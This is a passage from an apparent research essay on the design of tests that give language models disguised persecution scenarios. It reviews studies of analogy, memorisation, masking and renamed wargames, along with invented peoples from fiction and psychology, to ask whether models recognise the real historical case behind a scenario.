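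Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the matching stories often followed the originals sentence by sentence, so a model could choose the right one from the wording. When they rewrote the matching stories to remove this parallel, GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, and the human score fell from 78% to 70%. Lewis and Mitchell caution that 18 stories are too few to establish that the rewriting reduced GPT-4's accuracy more than people's. GPT-4 also remained about as accurate as the people.

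The order of the answers made a clearer difference. With the original wording, GPT-4 was right in all 18 cases when the matching story came first, but in only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% either way. A model whose answers depend on the order of the stories is not consistently comparing causes.

These wrong answers did not especially resemble the original story. Tests with wrong answers that do are harder and closer to the problem of leakage. *Zero-shot Comparison of Large Language Models (LLMs) Reasoning Abilities on Long-text Analogies* (2025) had thirteen models rank stories by how analogous they were to an original. GPT-4 had the best score on one set, at 70%, and the models tended to give too much weight to similar characters and settings. In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues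 (2026) give a similar summary of earlier results, in which models matched people when analogous stories also looked alike but often scored below chance when they did not.

Khojasteh and colleagues got better results by having a model describe each event more generally before comparing the stories. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" became a "struggle", which can correspond to the loss of a relationship in another story. This suggests that the details were part of the difficulty.

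Newer models have largely overcome it. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) used short stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs. For each story, a model scored 20 others. Some illustrated the same proverb, in similar or different surroundings, and some looked similar but had another message. Given one story that illustrated the same proverb and one that didn't, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the right one higher 89% of the time. Two small Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion weights, did so 49% and 45% of the time, no better than guessing. On a stricter measure of the whole ranking, where 1 is perfect, the two large models scored about 0.82 and the small ones about 0.35.

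Sharing a proverb is a looser likeness than sharing a chain of causes, so the result does not transfer directly to persecution. Still, it would be risky to assume that a strong model will fail to recognise the German case just because the invented group, the Oshel, now carry salt.

### What happens inside a model

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, examined the internal activity of small open models to find where they go wrong, which scores alone do not reveal. They began with incomplete analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept an analogy only if the model already knew both facts but could not complete it without the first pair.

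The models' middle and upper layers (the later stages of processing) contained information about the individual people and books whether the models were right or wrong. These layers contained much less information about the relation, here "author of", when the models were wrong.

The researchers then tried to repair the wrong answers. Replacing the first pair with one from an analogy the model had solved corrected up to 38.4% of them. For the rest, they copied the model's internal state at the second name, "Jane Austen" in this example, to the word "as", which links the two halves. This corrected up to 38.1% of the remaining cases. The models had evidently extracted the relation in these cases but failed to apply it to the new item. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who can usually apply a relation easily once they have found it.

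A second experiment paired each original story with an analogous story and with a distractor that shared many of the original's nouns. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct could tell the two kinds of pair apart with an average accuracy of 82.9% in the middle layers. These layers therefore contained information about the analogy, though this does not prove that the model used it.

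Lee and colleagues also measured how closely the model aligned two stories by counting the word pairs that were each other's best match in the model's internal representation. "Water" in a story about a house could pair with "air" in a story about lungs. The original story aligned better with the analogous story throughout the layers when the model chose correctly, but better with the distractor in most layers when it chose wrongly. In these failures, surface resemblance had interfered with the mapping itself, a stage at which people are fairly good at ignoring it.

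### Asking a model for a historical parallel

The work that comes closest to testing retrieval is *Past Meets Present* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers described an event to GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.1 8B and asked for a similar one from history. Twenty of the events had a widely accepted parallel, such as the 1918 influenza pandemic for Covid-19, while another 160, mostly from war, politics, culture and society, had no widely accepted parallel.

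For the events without an accepted answer, the researchers needed a score. They had GPT-4 summarise each pair of events under four headings and rate their abstract similarity from 1 to 4. The formula is

score = the sum, over the four headings, of weight × abstract similarity × max(0.35 − word overlap, 0).

The weights are 0.5 for the topic, 1 for the background and 2 each for the process and the result. A parallel therefore scores well if the events developed in similar ways but the descriptions share few words. The highest possible score is 7.7.

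When the researchers asked directly for a parallel, GPT-3.5 averaged 3.97 on the famous events and 3.69 on the others, and Llama averaged 3.90 and 3.73. History students who ranked GPT-3.5's answers also found that direct questioning did well on the famous events and poorly on the rest. Li and colleagues suspect that the famous comparisons were already in the models' training data. If so, the models could repeat an existing comparison without having to find the parallel. The same could easily happen with the Oshel, since commentators have compared many persecutions to the Nazi one.

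The models also tended to propose events that shared countries or people with the original event rather than its central idea, which Li and colleagues call stereotyping. They did this less when they criticised their own candidates and replaced the unsuitable ones, which raised GPT-3.5's averages to 4.18 and 3.93. The stereotyping looks like the human reliance on surface similarity, at least in two fairly weak models.

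The wording of a description also affected the comparison. When the researchers described the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 as a defence of democracy by people whose voices had gone unheard, GPT-3.5 compared it to the storming of the Bastille. When they described it as an assault on a legitimate election, GPT-3.5 compared it to the Reichstag fire, which the Nazis used as a pretext to suspend civil liberties. But GPT-3.5 compared Edward Snowden's leaks to the Pentagon Papers in response to both of two opposed descriptions. These are selected examples, and the descriptions differed in their account of people's motives as well as in tone.

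### Whether the human split holds for models

People tend to recall a past case because it resembles the new one on the surface, then match the two by the relations within them. Language models do not seem to follow this pattern in any simple way. In weaker models, surface resemblance disrupted the matching too. Stronger models can often match stories by their relations even when a misleading resemblance is available, and in one comparison models relied on relations more than people did. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) collected 1,400 ideas that people and models had developed by borrowing from an unrelated field. People mostly borrowed visible features, while models mostly borrowed a mechanism or a way of organising something. This is the opposite of what a tester might expect, but a single researcher rated all the ideas, and inventing something is not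 the same as judging a danger.

The four steps may not be separate in a model. A person usually has to think of Germany before comparing it with anything. But training on thousands of texts about Germany has already adjusted a model's weights, and the model uses those weights in every answer, whether or not it represents the German case as such.

Historical resemblance can push every model in the same direction without making them all act alike. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which put models in charge of invented states in a Cold War setting, reports that they behaved very differently under the same historical framing. The paper fairly concludes that the framing did not determine their decisions, but this does not show that the resemblance had little effect.

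For the Oshel, the most important uncertainty is how often a model draws on a historical parallel when nobody asks for one, as in a test of persecution. Li and colleagues asked openly for a parallel, and the other studies of stories supplied the candidates, so none of these experiments measured this. New trades and a new holy day may not keep Germany out of the answer, because a strong model might recognise the case from the accusation, the exclusion and the armed volunteers alone. Whether that would already amount to recognising the process is a separate question.

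## Invented peoples that already carry real associations

Novelists, television writers and psychologists have long invented peoples, and several of the best-known ones had real associations from early on, sometimes because the inventor put them there on purpose. A tester who gives the Oshel salt boats instead of shops is assuming that the new details have no such associations. The tester assumes the same of the made-up name, since a model should have nothing to recall about a people who do not exist.

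### Tolkien's Dwarves

The Dwarves in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* are bearded miners and smiths who live under the mountains of an invented world. Tolkien took them from Germanic and Norse myth, but he also likened them to Jews, "at once native and alien in their habitations", in a 1955 letter to the novelist Naomi Mitchison, which the blog Sibilant Fricative (2023) quotes. He wrote that they spoke the language of the country they lived in, with an accent from their own private language.

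Tolkien repeated the comparison in a BBC interview, which Sibilant Fricative dates to 1965. Soloveichik (2016), in *The Secret Jews of The Hobbit*, dates it to 1971 and quotes him saying the Dwarves' words were "constructed to be Semitic". According to The Forward's *The secret Jewish history of 'Lord of the Rings'*, the Tolkien scholar John Rateliff also concluded that Tolkien modelled the sounds of the Dwarves' language on Hebrew.

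The plot of *The Hobbit* adds to the resemblance. A dragon has driven the Dwarves from their mountain, and they sing of going back. Soloveichik repeats a comparison of this song to the laments that Jews recite for the destruction of Jerusalem. The Dwarves also love gold, which has led critics to ask whether Tolkien was repeating an old slander about Jews. According to The Forward, Tolkien said that he had not at first intended to make the Dwarves Jewish. If so, he may have created part of the likeness before he noticed it, and a tester who writes a scenario in an afternoon can easily do the same.

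Tolkien nevertheless denied that he wrote allegory. Tolkien Medieval and Modern's *Tolkien’s Jewish Question* (2014) contrasts his remark about Jews with his lasting opposition to explicit allegory. In the foreword to the second edition of *The Lord of the Rings*, he distinguished allegory, in which the author decides what the story stands for, from "applicability", which leaves readers free to connect the story with their own lives or with history.

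This distinction doesn't protect testers from leakage, because it concerns the author's intentions, and leakage depends on what the reader does with the text. A model can apply the Oshel's story to Nazi Germany even if the tester didn't write it as an allegory.

### The Bajorans

The Bajorans of *Star Trek* had several real counterparts. They first appeared in the 1991 *Next Generation* episode "Ensign Ro" and became central to the later series *Deep Space Nine*. A neighbouring military power, the Cardassians, occupied their planet for decades, forced many of them into labour camps and turned many others into refugees.

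Rick Berman, one of the producers, acknowledged that the Palestinians had influenced the portrayal of the Bajorans. He also named "The Kurds…the Jews in the 1940s, the boat people from Haiti", and described homelessness and terrorism as problems of every age, according to Giant Freakin Robot's *Star Trek Fan-Favorite Species Has Controversial Inspiration*. Michael Piller, who wrote the episode's script, broadly agreed. Others put more weight on the Palestinian parallel. According to the podcast Women at Warp (2024), Michelle Forbes, who played Ensign Ro, specifically mentioned Palestine, and one of the podcast's hosts remarks on how often the people behind the show referred to the Palestinians.

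The four peoples Berman compared to the Bajorans suffered different fates. For example, the Nazis murdered most of the Jews under their rule, and the United States sent back many of the Haitian boat people. A reader who tries to predict the Bajorans' fate from these histories therefore gets several answers, whereas a reader who takes the Dwarves for Jews has one history to draw on. This is the attraction of composite settings, which take their features from several real cases.

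Readers can still reduce the mixture to one real group, though. In Women at Warp's *The Occupation of Bajor as a Representation of the Jewish Diaspora*, the writer recalls how a friend introduced a Bajoran character: "They're space Jews." The writer then looks for parallels with Jewish history and admits that the comparison fails in places. But the friend's description is much easier to remember than Berman's list.

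### From a fantasy people to a real one by way of the critics

A language model's training text probably includes much of this commentary alongside the fiction. The commentary matters because it states the connection outright. For example, many essays about *The Hobbit* mention Jews, although the book itself never does.

Suppose a tester wants a case as unlike Germany as possible, and invents a people of bearded goldsmiths who have lost their mountain city and speak a private language at home. Even if the tester never thought of Jews, a model could connect the goldsmiths to Tolkien's Dwarves, and the Dwarves to Jews, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Whether models make such connections when they judge a danger is an open question, but the tester has no reason to include details that allow them.

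The way a fictional story ends can also affect a model's rating. Tolkien's Dwarves win back their mountain, and the Bajorans outlast the occupation. A model that recognised either plot might rate the danger lower than the events justify. This would look like a failure to recognise the warning signs, even though the low rating came from the story's ending.

Fantasy races also bring in the assumption that race determines character, as critics have complained it does in Tolkien's world. Someone reading a scenario about dwarves or orcs may therefore accept this as fact, whereas persecutors usually have to persuade people of it.

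### Hartley's Wallonians

Psychologists, by contrast, invented peoples to study attitudes to groups that nobody had met. In *Problems in Prejudice* (1946), Eugene Hartley asked American students what they thought of various groups, including three that did not exist, the Danireans, the Pireneans and the Wallonians. Students who were prejudiced against Jews and Black people tended to reject the invented groups too.

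Because the Danireans were invented, the students could not have based their attitudes toward them on experience. This fits the conclusion that the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif drew two years later, from Hartley's work and other research, in *The Necessity of Considering Current Issues as Part and Parcel*. He argued that people learn their prejudices from a ranking their own society already holds, rather than from contact with the groups concerned. In the United States, that ranking ran from Americans, Canadians and the English at the top, through northern and then southern Europeans, down to Black people, Chinese and Turks.

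Hartley did not rule out that the sound of the names influenced the students' answers. "Pireneans" is very close to "Pyreneans", the people of the mountains between France and Spain, so a student who had never heard of Pireneans could still have placed them near the Spanish. "Wallonians" is even closer to a real name. The Walloons are the French-speaking people of southern Belgium, and Meuleman, Abts and Meeusen observe in *Walloons as general or specific others* that Hartley's imaginary Wallonians have had more resonance in research on prejudice than the real Walloons.

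This probably did little harm to Hartley's main result, since few American students in the 1940s can have held strong views about Walloons. The name would have been a poor choice in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, where Meuleman and colleagues describe a stereotype of lazy Walloons who live off hardworking Flemish taxpayers. A language model may have been trained on both the Belgian complaints and the American textbooks, so a name that is neutral for one group of people may not be neutral for the model. "Wallonians" has also become a famous example in the study of prejudice, and a model that recognises it could infer that it is being tested.

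### Niffites and Luupites

Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006) took far more trouble over names in *Easier Done Than Undone*, sixty years after Hartley. They wanted to know how easily people come to prefer one imagined group over another, so neither group could start with an advantage. Niffite names had a double consonant and ended in "nif", such as Eskannif, while Luupite names had a double vowel and ended in "lup", such as Neenolup. Every name had three syllables, was pronounceable and resembled no common word. The researchers had tested a larger pool of names beforehand and kept the most neutral, based on what people said about them and how quickly people sorted them with good or bad words.

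In the first experiment, 46 schoolgirls in Southampton learned about the groups in one of three ways. Some read a story about a conflict, some repeatedly saw the names paired with flattering or insulting adjectives, and some had to suppose that one group was good and the other bad. The researchers varied which group was the good one, so any feeling a participant had about the syllable "nif" would help the good side in some versions and the bad side in others.

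All three methods led the girls to state a preference, and supposing also produced one on the sorting test. But the researchers had to exclude 14 of the 46 girls for mixing up which group was which. Names that follow the same pattern are easy to confuse, at least for people.

A second experiment, with university students, is more relevant to leakage. The students first learned to prefer one of two other groups, the Jebbians and the Haasians. Some then had to assume that these groups were equivalent to the Niffites and Luupites, about whom they had read nothing. This assumption alone carried the preference over to the new names. Someone who decides that the Oshel "are" the Jews of Germany makes a similar assumption. In two further experiments, Gregg and colleagues found that such automatic preferences were hard to reverse once formed, unlike the preferences people report.

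### Zarpies and the form of a sentence

Readers form assumptions about a group from the way a text describes it, even when its name is neutral. The psychologist Marjorie Rhodes (2025) reviews research on generics, statements about a whole category such as "Zarpies love to eat flowers". The Zarpies are an invented people whom Rhodes and her colleagues have used for years in experiments with children. The picture books for these experiments show Zarpies of different sexes, ages and skin colours so that children cannot match them to a group they already know. Children who hear a generic infer that many Zarpies share the trait, and that a Zarpie would grow up to have it whatever its surroundings.

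The type of trait can also affect how people explain a group's characteristics. In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, Noyes and Keil (2020) described a new group to 240 American children aged 4 to 9, using generics about either biological or cultural traits. The children never attributed the traits to coincidence. The 4- and 5-year-olds attributed them to upbringing, while the older children attributed them to an inborn nature or upbringing, depending on which type of trait they had heard about.

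These findings are about children and may not hold for language models, but it takes little effort to keep the form of the sentences the same across scenarios. The Turavi scenario says, without a qualifier, that "the Turavi own cattle", whereas the Oshel scenario says "many of them are traders and physicians". A tester who compared the two would be varying the form of the sentence along with the historical case. Likewise, when the Oshel are rewritten as salt carriers, the text should say that *many* of them carry salt, so that only the occupation changes.

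### Choosing a name

The first check is a web search, which should cover similar spellings and include surnames, places, languages, fiction and psychology experiments as well as ethnic groups. "Turavi" is one letter away from Turabi, the surname of a Sudanese Islamist leader, which is an unfortunate association for a people in a story about ethnic violence. Some of Gregg and colleagues' names would also fail this check. Haas is a common German and Dutch surname, and the ending of "Niffites" recalls the Canaanites, Moabites and other peoples of the Bible. Gregg and colleagues checked their names against common words, which suited English-speaking participants, but a language model is trained on text in many languages.

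Almost any pronounceable name also resembles some real language or language family, so complete neutrality is probably impossible. But a tester can find out what the model associates with a name, much as Gregg and colleagues tried out their names on people. For instance, the tester could put the name in a bare sentence such as "The Oshel live in this country" and ask the model a hundred times which language and religion the Oshel probably have. If most replies mention Hebrew, the name is a bad choice for a scenario about persecuted traders. Scattered replies suggest that the name has no strong association, but they don't prove it.

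Some association will usually survive, so the tester should also rotate the names across the roles. With three names and three roles (say, the persecuted group, the majority and the former foreign rulers), three versions are enough for every name to fill every role once. The tester should report the result for each version as well as the average. Suppose a model rates the danger as high in 90 of 100 runs when the persecuted traders are called Oshel, but in 78 and 79 runs with the other two names. The average of about 82 hides this difference, which may arise because a Hebrew-sounding name and a trading minority together suggest a case that neither would suggest alone.

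Stock fantasy races are best left out, even under new names, because their traits still make them recognisable. Bearded goldsmiths, for example, are recognisable as dwarves even if they are called something else.

### The story behind the names

None of these rules covers the roles and events in a story. In the one that Gregg and colleagues gave their participants, for example, a progressive people breaks away from an authoritarian military state and founds a prosperous colony. The old state grows envious, invades and massacres them. The instructions described this as a "real historical conflict" with the identities of the groups concealed, which gave readers a reason to guess which conflict it was. At the end, the researchers asked how meaningful the participants' attitudes were and which group the text was meant to make look good, but not whether the story had reminded anyone of a real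 war.

The Niffite researchers did not need to ask what the story brought to mind. They were comparing attitudes to two names, and either name could be given to the victims, so any association could attach to either. Swapping names does not protect a test of how a model judges the danger itself, because the events stay the same. Every version of the Niffite story contains the envy, invasion and massacre, and every renamed version of the Oshel scenario contains the lost war, the accusation and the armed volunteers. Invented countries in wargames have the same weakness when their alliances and borders follow a real conflict.

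## Whether models can identify a source once the names are gone

A model can often name the real source of a text even after the names, dates and numbers are removed. The clearest evidence comes from finance, where researchers test whether a model can predict how a company will do by using past events whose outcomes they know. But a model that recognises the company may simply remember what happened to it, just as a model that recognises the Jews of Germany in the Oshel may remember the Holocaust.

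### Masked earnings calls

Large companies report to investors in quarterly earnings calls, which the chief executive usually opens with a statement. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) took these statements from calls between 2006 and 2023 and replaced the names, numbers, places and dates with labels such as "location_x". They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to identify the company, quarter and year.

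| Companies | Calls | Company correct | Quarter and year correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 74 | 100% | 93.2% |
| Meta | 49 | 100% | 2.0% |
| Microsoft | 73 | 100% | 1.4% |
| Large companies | 593 | 65.8% | 8.1% |
| Medium companies | 586 | 40.8% | 7.3% |
| Small companies | 466 | 30.9% | 5.8% |

The gap between Apple's dates and Meta's may be due more to how the calls were dated than to what GPT-4o remembers. Apple's financial year starts about three months before the calendar year, so in January Apple reports on its first quarter while Meta reports on the fourth quarter of the previous year. If the researchers dated each call by the day it took place, GPT-4o was marked wrong whenever it gave the quarter that Meta was reporting on. It got the year right for 73% of Meta's calls, close to the 75% that this mismatch would produce. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that the masking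 hid the dates.

One of the masked texts came from Ethan Allen, an American furniture maker. GPT-4o named the company and correctly dated the call to the first quarter of 2018. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call the language generic, and much of it is, but some of the phrases narrow the field:

- The speaker mentions wholesale orders and a "Retail Division", so the company both makes goods and sells them in its own shops.
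- The shops are "design centers", which is Ethan Allen's term for them.
- There is also a "contract division", which supplies large customers.
- Earnings rose partly because of a "change in the tax laws", and the United States cut its corporate tax rate at the start of 2018.

The masking removed only names, numbers, places and dates, so it left these details in. The researchers did not remove the details one at a time, so nobody knows which ones GPT-4o needed. But many companies have shops, and many have a contract division, so the details identify the source mainly in combination, as the trades, the holy day and the lost war do in the Oshel scenario.

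GPT-4o was much better at recognising famous companies than obscure ones, presumably because people write more about them. The Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide are among the most famous persecutions, so a tester who copied a less familiar case, such as the 1937 massacre of Haitians in the Dominican Republic, would probably make the source harder to name. Even so, GPT-4o recognised small companies in almost a third of their calls with thousands of companies to choose from, and there are far fewer well-documented persecutions.

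The model did not need to have read the text before. In another test, Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o masked news headlines in groups of ten or more, each group about one company in one month. It named the company for 21% of the 8,714 groups from before its training data ended, and for 29% of the 133 groups from afterwards. The two sets cover different mixes of companies, so the difference means little. But GPT-4o cannot have memorised the later headlines, so it must have recognised the companies from the kind of news they made. Similarly, a model reading the Oshel scenario for the first time cannot have memorised it, but could recognise the historical case from the kind of events described.

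GPT-4o identified companies much less reliably from single headlines. For the largest tenth of companies, it named the right one 7.5% of the time. That is five times the rate for a random guess, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%. Similarly, a model that answered "the Holocaust" to every story about a mistreated minority would identify the source of the Oshel scenario every time. Suppose a model names Germany in 95 of 100 runs of that scenario, but also in 60 of 100 runs of a scenario that copies no particular case. Much of its success would then come from a default answer, so a tester also has to count wrong identifications.

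Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that masking has certainly failed when a model identifies the source, but it may also have failed when the model does not, because a different question or clue might bring out the model's knowledge of the source.

Since disguise is so difficult, a tester might prefer to tell the model to ignore real history. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried something similar when they asked GPT-4o for American economic growth in each quarter and told it to use nothing it knew from after 2010. When this instruction appeared only in the system message, which sets general rules for a conversation, 98% of the model's answers for later quarters fell on the correct side of 2.5%. When the instruction also appeared in the question, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got 69% of the rest right. This looks more obedient, but a model that still had the figures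 and withheld them could give the same answers. (The researchers also prove more generally that forecasts of events a model has already read about cannot show whether it used skill or memory.)

### Roles and relationships

Masking replaces words but leaves in place who did what to whom. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *LLM-Redactor*, which compares ways to hide private information in text sent to a chatbot. Some of their test texts identify a person only through a role and a relationship, such as a company's finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. The relationship remains even if a program deletes the company's name or a model rewrites the sentence to be about a senior executive and a spouse.

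The researchers used another model to check whether 20 of these texts still identified the person or organisation. It judged that 95% did after redaction, and that all of them did after redaction and rewriting.

These figures are weak evidence. With 20 texts, the difference between 95% and 100% is one text. The judge was a small Llama model with 3 billion weights, and it had the correct answer before it decided. It also gave the original texts, with nothing removed, a score of only 95%, so it may have been accepting nearly every answer. The researchers had made up the people, so the test could not show whether a reader would recognise a real person from the description.

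Their explanation is more convincing than their numbers. They argue that the relationships survive because they are the content of the message, and a text without them would be useless. The same is true of the Turavi scenario. The foreign rulers' favour and later departure point to Rwanda whatever names are used, but they are also part of why the Turavi are in danger.

### Story characters under new names

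Some replacement names can hide a source better than others. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, asked three models to name the source of 200 passages of about 300 words from 40 popular television series, films and novels. They tested the passages with the original names, with plain labels such as "P0", with new names from the same culture (Sheldon and Amy became Andrew and Sally) and with names from another culture (Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang).

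| Names in the passage | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Labels | 56% | 22% | 48% |
| Same culture | 56% | 52% | 58% |
| Another culture | 40% | 24% | 32% |

For all three models, names from another culture hid the work better than names from the same culture. "Oshel" is a same-culture replacement because it sounds Hebrew. A name that sounded Finnish or Thai would probably hide the German case better, although it would bring its own associations.

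The passages contained real dialogue, so the models may have recognised the lines rather than the characters or the plot. The Oshel scenario borrows no sentences from a history book, so its source should be harder to name than the sources of these passages.

Jiang and Ferraro also measured how much the new names affected the models' answers to questions about the stories, which is closer to measuring dependence than identifiability. With names from another culture, GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying the speaker fell from 78.2% to 32.0%. The abstract gives this drop, the largest in the study, as 45.2 points, although the two figures differ by 46.2. On questions about a character's personality, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 56% to 52%.

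The new names hardly affected people. Three graduate students answered a sample of the questions, and their accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The group was small, but two of them had never watched the series and so had to rely on the text. Most of GPT-4o's drop in accuracy on the speaker questions therefore probably came from being less able to recall facts about the characters.

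Judging the danger to the Oshel seems more like judging a personality than guessing a speaker, because the text describes the behaviour that matters. The new name alone probably would not cause a 46-point drop. The effect could still be substantial, since Llama's accuracy on the personality questions fell from 62% to 46%.

### Disguised episodes from history

The closest test to one on disguised historical events uses disputes from the history of science. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an open model with 20 billion weights on five scientific disputes, three historical and two made up. For each dispute, the model had to decide which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation. One dispute set Einstein's account of motion against Hendrik Lorentz's, which relied on an invisible aether. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the original names, but in only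 48% when arbitrary labels replaced every name, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers conclude that the model behaved as though it were recalling the answers rather than judging the disputes. Their results for the separate disputes are less tidy:

| Dispute | Original names | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein and Lorentz | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals | 100% | 50% |
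| Dark energy | 67% | 42% |
| The two made-up disputes | 83% | 25% |

Accuracy fell furthest on the made-up disputes, even though they had no history to recall. The labels must have removed something besides cues to memory, perhaps the ordinary meaning of the terms. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) gives other examples in which anonymising a question removed information that the model needed. So if a model rates a scenario as less dangerous after a tester renames everything in it, that does not prove that the earlier rating came from memory.

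The model's perfect score on Einstein and Lorentz is also ambiguous. The model may have recognised the most famous of the disputes without the names, or the right answer may have been clear from the description alone.

Before using a disguised text, some researchers now test whether a model can identify its source. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), a masked financial text passes only if a second model can identify neither the company nor the date. *SocietyBench* (2026) uses a more elaborate procedure for timelines of real events. It replaces the names, shifts all the dates by the same interval and asks a panel of models to name the event. It discards the event if any model can name it. If the best answer gives only the kind of event, the procedure removes more clues and repeats the question, for up to five rounds.

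The rule about kinds of event would remove too much if applied to persecution. A model that reads about the Oshel and replies "this looks like the early stages of a genocide" has named a kind of event, but it may have done so by recognising the process, which is the ability under test. The panel should object only when a model names a particular case.

### Countries named after colours

*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) describes simulations of the world wars in which the researchers renamed the countries and slightly changed the facts so that the models would not replay the real events.

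Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of eight nations named after colours. All five models they tested escalated at times, even when the game began without a crisis. The researchers had based the nations on simplified real ones and changed some details so that the models would be less likely to make the connection. Many readers will make it anyway:

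- Red regards Pink as "a renegade province", few countries recognise Pink, and Blue has long supported its security. These are China, Taiwan and the United States.
- White has become independent of Purple, which has "member states", and once ruled Yellow as a colony. These are Britain, the European Union and India.
- Orange wants its historic borders back. In one version it invades Purple from three sides and accuses it of fascism, as Russia did to Ukraine in 2022.

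Purple is based on both the European Union and Ukraine. White left it as Britain left the EU, and Orange invades it as Russia invaded Ukraine. Both sources are still recognisable, because each relationship matches a different real event.

Rivera and colleagues studied how the models acted but did not examine which countries they took the colours for. A model that recognised Russia in Orange might have acted as it expected Russia to act. The researchers suggest instead that the models escalated because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. In that case, the models could have learned the pattern from the literature as a whole, and recognising a particular country would have mattered less. The experiment did not test either explanation.

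*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used invented names instead of colours. In its scenario, Oceana launches a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland, which has ties to a distant power called Paxon. Drinkall altered details of the nations "to avoid direct associations" with real ones, but the opening sentence of each game placed the fighting in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Only the region differed between the three versions, so it worked much like the boxcars and small boats in Gilovich's invented crisis.

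Across 90 games with three models, the region had no detectable effect on how often the models attacked civilian targets. The models may have ignored the region, or the rest of the text may have outweighed it. Oceana opens with missile and air strikes, lands troops on Eastland's northern coast and hopes to win before outside powers step in. Drinkall took the structure of the opening attack from a well-known series of wargames about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, so a model could have recognised Taiwan even in the games set in Eastern Europe. Each region had only 30 games, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

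### When renaming changes nothing

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, compared prompts that named real countries with prompts that replaced the names with colours. They asked five models to advise the American president in a crisis with China over Taiwan, and collected 20 answers to the same prompt in each simulation. They measured inconsistency as the average difference in meaning across all pairs of answers.

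The inconsistency hardly changed for most models. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in both follow-up incidents the researchers added to the crisis, and GPT-4o mini, in one of them. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the models' biases about particular countries did not affect how consistent their advice was.

The other reading of the result is that the answers did not change because most of the models still recognised Taiwan despite the colour names, so any bias about the countries affected both versions. The renamed crisis still has a territory whose sovereignty is disputed, a power that wants more control over it and another power that protects it with warships.

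The measure can also miss a change in advice between the two versions, because it only compares answers to the same prompt. A model might recommend a blockade every time with the real names and negotiations every time with colours in their place, and it would still be perfectly consistent in both versions.

A tester can narrow the possibilities by asking the model, in a separate conversation, which real case the renamed text resembles.

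| | The model still names the source | The model no longer names the source |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer stays the same | It may still rely on the source. The renaming tested only the effect of the names. | It probably did not rely on the source. |
| Its answer changes | The old names or the new ones had an effect of their own. | It has lost either its memory of the source or information it needed. |

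Suppose a tester presents the Turavi scenario once with the name "Tutsi" and once with "Turavi", and the model rates the danger as high both times. The matching ratings don't by themselves show that the model has recognised the process, because both versions include the cattle, the identity cards, the departed foreign rulers and the hostile radio speakers. If the model can still name Rwanda, the result belongs in the top left of the table and shows only that the model didn't need the word "Tutsi".

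It is uncertain how often a current model would name Rwanda. The scenario may be hard to identify because it is much shorter than the opening of an earnings call and its wording is new, but nearly every sentence contains a distinctive detail and the source is very famous. A search in December 2026 found no test that asked models to identify a disguised persecution, and no study like the one on earnings calls that used that year's leading models. Most of the evidence on identification comes from GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and newer ones may well be better at recognising a disguised source.

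## Whether recognising the case means missing the process

Suppose a model warns that the Turavi are in serious danger and, when asked afterwards, replies that they resemble the Tutsi. A sceptic might dismiss the warning with this argument:

1. The scenario lets the model identify a famous persecution.
2. The famous case gives the model the outcome without the steps that led to it.
3. The model's answer rests on that outcome.
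4. A correct warning therefore does not show that the model grasps the process.

The first premise is plausible, because GPT-4o could name many companies from masked earnings calls and the Rwandan genocide is much better known than most companies. The other two premises are less certain. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a correct warning is weak evidence or no evidence.

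### Recognising a case by its steps

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines *memorisation* narrowly, as reproducing or retrieving previously seen text almost word for word, which usually works only if the wording has barely changed. In this sense, a model that recognises Germany in the Oshel scenario is not relying on memorisation, because the scenario is new. It has matched the content of the scenario to Germany, and whether the sceptic's argument holds depends on which details it used.

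If the model recognised Germany from the city traders and their holy day, the sceptic has a point. Those details are not steps towards mass violence, so the model could have predicted the ending from them without considering the steps. But if the model still names Germany after the Oshel are changed to salt carriers, it has to recognise a good part of the process to find the match, because it has to register that a party in power is blaming a minority for a lost war, taking away that minority's rights and arming its own followers.

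The sceptic can reply that a model could detect the steps without taking account of why they matter. It could use the armed volunteers only to identify the case as Germany, just as it could use the holy day. It might then give the same warning even after a court had disbanded the volunteers, whereas a model that took account of their importance should lower its rating.

Histories of Nazi Germany describe the boycotts, laws and deportations at length, so a model that recalls this famous case can recall the steps as well as the outcome. The harder question is whether it uses those steps, or stops reading the new scenario closely once it has recognised the case.

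### Puzzles with a changed condition

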